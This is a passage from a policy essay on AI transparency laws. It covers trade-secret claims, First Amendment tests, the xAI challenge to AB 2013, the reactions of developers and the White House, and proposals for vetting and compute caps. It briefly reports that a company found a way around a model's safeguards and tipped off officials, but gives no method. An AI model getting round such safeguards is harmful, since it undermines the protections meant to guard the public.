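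The harm from disclosing trade secrets is harder to estimate. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013, the state's law on training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The argument is sound in principle, and the judge accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets. But Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that xAI described its secrets too abstractly for him to rule in its favour at that stage. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he also complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". A company that wants an exemption should be able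 to tell a judge, in private if necessary, which fact a competitor could exploit and how. Disclosure raises similar questions about security, and giving different audiences different amounts of detail resolves most of them.

Supporters of transparency most underestimate the risk of false reassurance. Shen and colleagues cite Monika Zalnieriute's work on "transparency-washing", in which big technology companies benefit from an illusion of change. Legislators might similarly pass a disclosure law and consider the problem solved. California's experience so far suggests otherwise, since its lawmakers introduced two much tougher bills only fifteen months after passing SB 53. Thin reports may still mislead customers and voters who read only the headline, but voluntary system cards can too.

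Governments also have to pay people to read the reports. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants Congress to give the center at least $100 million a year. Without funding for people to read the reports, the benefits of disclosure shrink much faster than its costs.

### Whether the American government can compel it

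The First Amendment protects companies as well as people, and it restricts laws that force them to speak as well as laws that silence them. A disclosure law's chances in court depend heavily on which of three tests the judge applies:

| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
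| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other speech that the state dictates | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Most disclosure laws pass the first test, but few pass the third. The easiest test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about Philip Zauderer, a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose that possibility.

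*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes how courts have narrowed this precedent. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a Californian law that made crisis pregnancy centres post notices about their services. It said abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic", so the lenient test did not apply. Companies have since argued that many kinds of factual disclosures are controversial. Courts have accepted this argument for cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagree about the risk, as they also do about the risks of AI.

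The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement because it made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". They suggested a state could still require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

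Another Ninth Circuit case may be a closer match for AI safety. It concerned a California law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children and explain how they would reduce them. The court blocked that requirement as well, because it made businesses "opine on and mitigate" the risk of harmful content. The assessments went to the attorney general on request and were not public, so a state can't assume that keeping reports confidential will save a reporting requirement in court.

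#### The xAI case

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued over AB 2013 in December 2025. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the training data summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models on the market. He rejected xAI's claim that the law was really an attempt to root out bias, noting that this language came from a supporter's testimony and not from the statute.

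But Bernal did not use the lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. He chose intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood. In the order, excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he also warned that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally too weak an interest to justify compelled speech. To defend a transparency law, a state therefore needs to explain what people will do with the information.

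xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse this decision on 18 November, and the court had published no ruling ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). If the judges apply strict scrutiny to AB 2013, companies could use the ruling against SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, who thinks xAI's chance of winning is "probably pretty low" but fears the consequences. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, so their courts would not have to follow the Ninth.

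Not all free speech advocates side with the company. The Knight First Amendment Institute usually litigates against government restrictions on speech, but it argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require companies to disclose accurate and useful information about commercial products.

#### The climate ruling and safety frameworks

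The Ninth Circuit's climate decision of 9 November, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, gives the best current indication of how it might treat safety frameworks, although it has nothing to do with AI. California had required three kinds of disclosure, and the judges treated them differently:

- Companies must report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and let this requirement stand, because these are facts about the company that matter to investors.
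- Companies would also have had to report emissions by suppliers and customers. The court applied strict scrutiny and found this requirement probably unconstitutional, because it concerns other people's conduct.
- A second law required reports on climate-related financial risk. The court found that law probably unconstitutional too. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that such reports require predictions about uncertain events and value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject.

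The panel was divided, and it decided only which claims were likely to succeed, so the result could change. If the reasoning stands, however, different parts of SB 53 have very different prospects:

| Disclosure under SB 53 | Closest precedent | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and intended uses | AB 2013 order | Good, since these are facts about a product |
| Incident reports | Companies' own emissions | Good, since these are events in the company's own operations |
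| Test results | Companies' own emissions | Fairly good if the company reports numbers and methods |
| Existing safety policies | The court's remark about existing moderation policies | Fairly good |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Climate risk reports; assessments of risks to children | Doubtful |

California would have good arguments in the last case. A developer's risk assessment is about its own product, and the statute defines catastrophe by deaths and damage, which are less ideological than hate speech or climate policy. Preventing mass death is as compelling an interest as a state can have, so the law might survive even strict scrutiny. But the state would have to show that nothing less burdensome would work. In the climate case, the court thought California could encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly instead.

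Judges who use that reasoning against AI disclosure laws could push legislators towards heavier regulation. A law that requires a company to describe a danger regulates its speech, whereas one that orders the company to limit the danger regulates its conduct, which the First Amendment mostly allows.

Sokhansanj and Arnold, who work at LawAI, advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, to tie disclosures to the company's products, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. This is sensible legal advice, but following it would leave out a developer's reasons for thinking a model safe enough to release, which are judgements and among the most useful things it can disclose. Legislators could get round this by requiring facts from the company and having a government institute publish its own judgement of them, since the government doesn't compel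 anyone's speech by publishing its own views.

The fifth premise is therefore true of most of what the current laws require, but uncertain for risk assessments. It is much less of a problem outside the United States.

### What the companies and the White House want

Some developers support compulsory disclosure. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, with sensitive material redacted, and making it illegal to lie about compliance. It suggested covering companies with either around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. This would have included a developer that spends heavily but has no revenue, which the revenue test in California's SB 53 does not. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

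OpenAI took longer. It fought SB 53 in 2025, but by August 2026, The Next Web reported, it wanted California to toughen the law.

Anthropic was asking for rules it already followed, and the unravelling model suggests it may have had a reason to. A company that publishes voluntarily bears a burden that its quieter competitors avoid, so it gains when a law requires them to disclose too. This self-interest doesn't make the proposal bad, but it is a reason to look at what companies resist. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

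Smaller companies and investors often make the opposite complaint, that large developers welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. The three state laws mostly avoid this problem through their compute and revenue thresholds. The objection would be much stronger if a legislature lowered the thresholds without reducing the paperwork.

The White House has opposed state disclosure laws mainly because it wants light, uniform national rules that don't slow American companies down. It also objects on constitutional grounds. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. As the climate ruling shows, this objection is serious for some disclosures and weak for others. The argument about speed is less convincing because the reports don't take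 long to write and the administration has itself interfered with companies.

On 12 June 2026, the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton recounts that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, received no such order. An administration that acts on a private tip needs better information as much as any regulator does, and the public had no way to judge whether the decision was right.

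### Critics who think disclosure is too weak

Sexton argues that the Fable episode shows the United States needs mandatory vetting before release. Someone independent would have to decide whether a model was safe to release, and a model that failed could not go on sale. Sexton notes that the FRONTIER bill does not require that decision before release, although the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency.

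The analogy with medicines is the best argument for vetting. Few people think a drug company should be free to sell a dangerous pill as long as it publishes the trial results. Yet a developer could announce that its model helps novices make a virus, explain why it is releasing the model anyway, and still comply fully with a disclosure law.

Sexton acknowledges that vetting has its own problems. Government agencies can take years to act, while developers release new frontier models within months. Giving the executive branch control over releases would also let a president punish a company for political reasons, as some people suspect happened to Anthropic. Licensed private auditors might be quicker and less political, but the developers would pay them. AI evaluators also lack tests as reliable as drug trials, and often can't tell a safe model from one that merely performs well on tests. Government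 approval based on weak evidence could reassure people more than a candid system card would, and so mislead them more.

Others want to restrict development itself. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company from developing advanced systems that spread the means for biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). On 7 December, Californian legislators introduced several bills, including an outright moratorium, SB 11. State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, has more detailed limits, including a cap on the share of computing power that the largest developers can spend on building more capable systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving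 laboratories and that the state would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would set minimum spending on safety and security and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research.

Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but would not have supported such a bill a year ago, because he feared officials would implement it badly. He now thinks AI systems that build their own successors could be less than a year away, so he considers waiting the greater risk. Someone who expects slower progress can accept the rest of his reasoning and still prefer to collect evidence first.

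Capping the share of computing power a company may spend on research also has an obvious weakness, because the amount allowed grows with the company's total. Under a 40% cap, a company that expands from 100 units to 200 can raise its research use from 40 units to 80. Mowshowitz says the bill also allows absolute limits on capability, which could address this, but those limits would depend on tests that nobody fully trusts.

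Limits of this kind would require more disclosure. Under SB 27, large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers, and outsiders would verify the reports, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. A regulator would need those figures to enforce a cap, just as it would need test results to vet a model. The figures also describe a company's own operations, so under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, requiring them might be easier to defend in court than SB 53's existing requirement for risk assessments.
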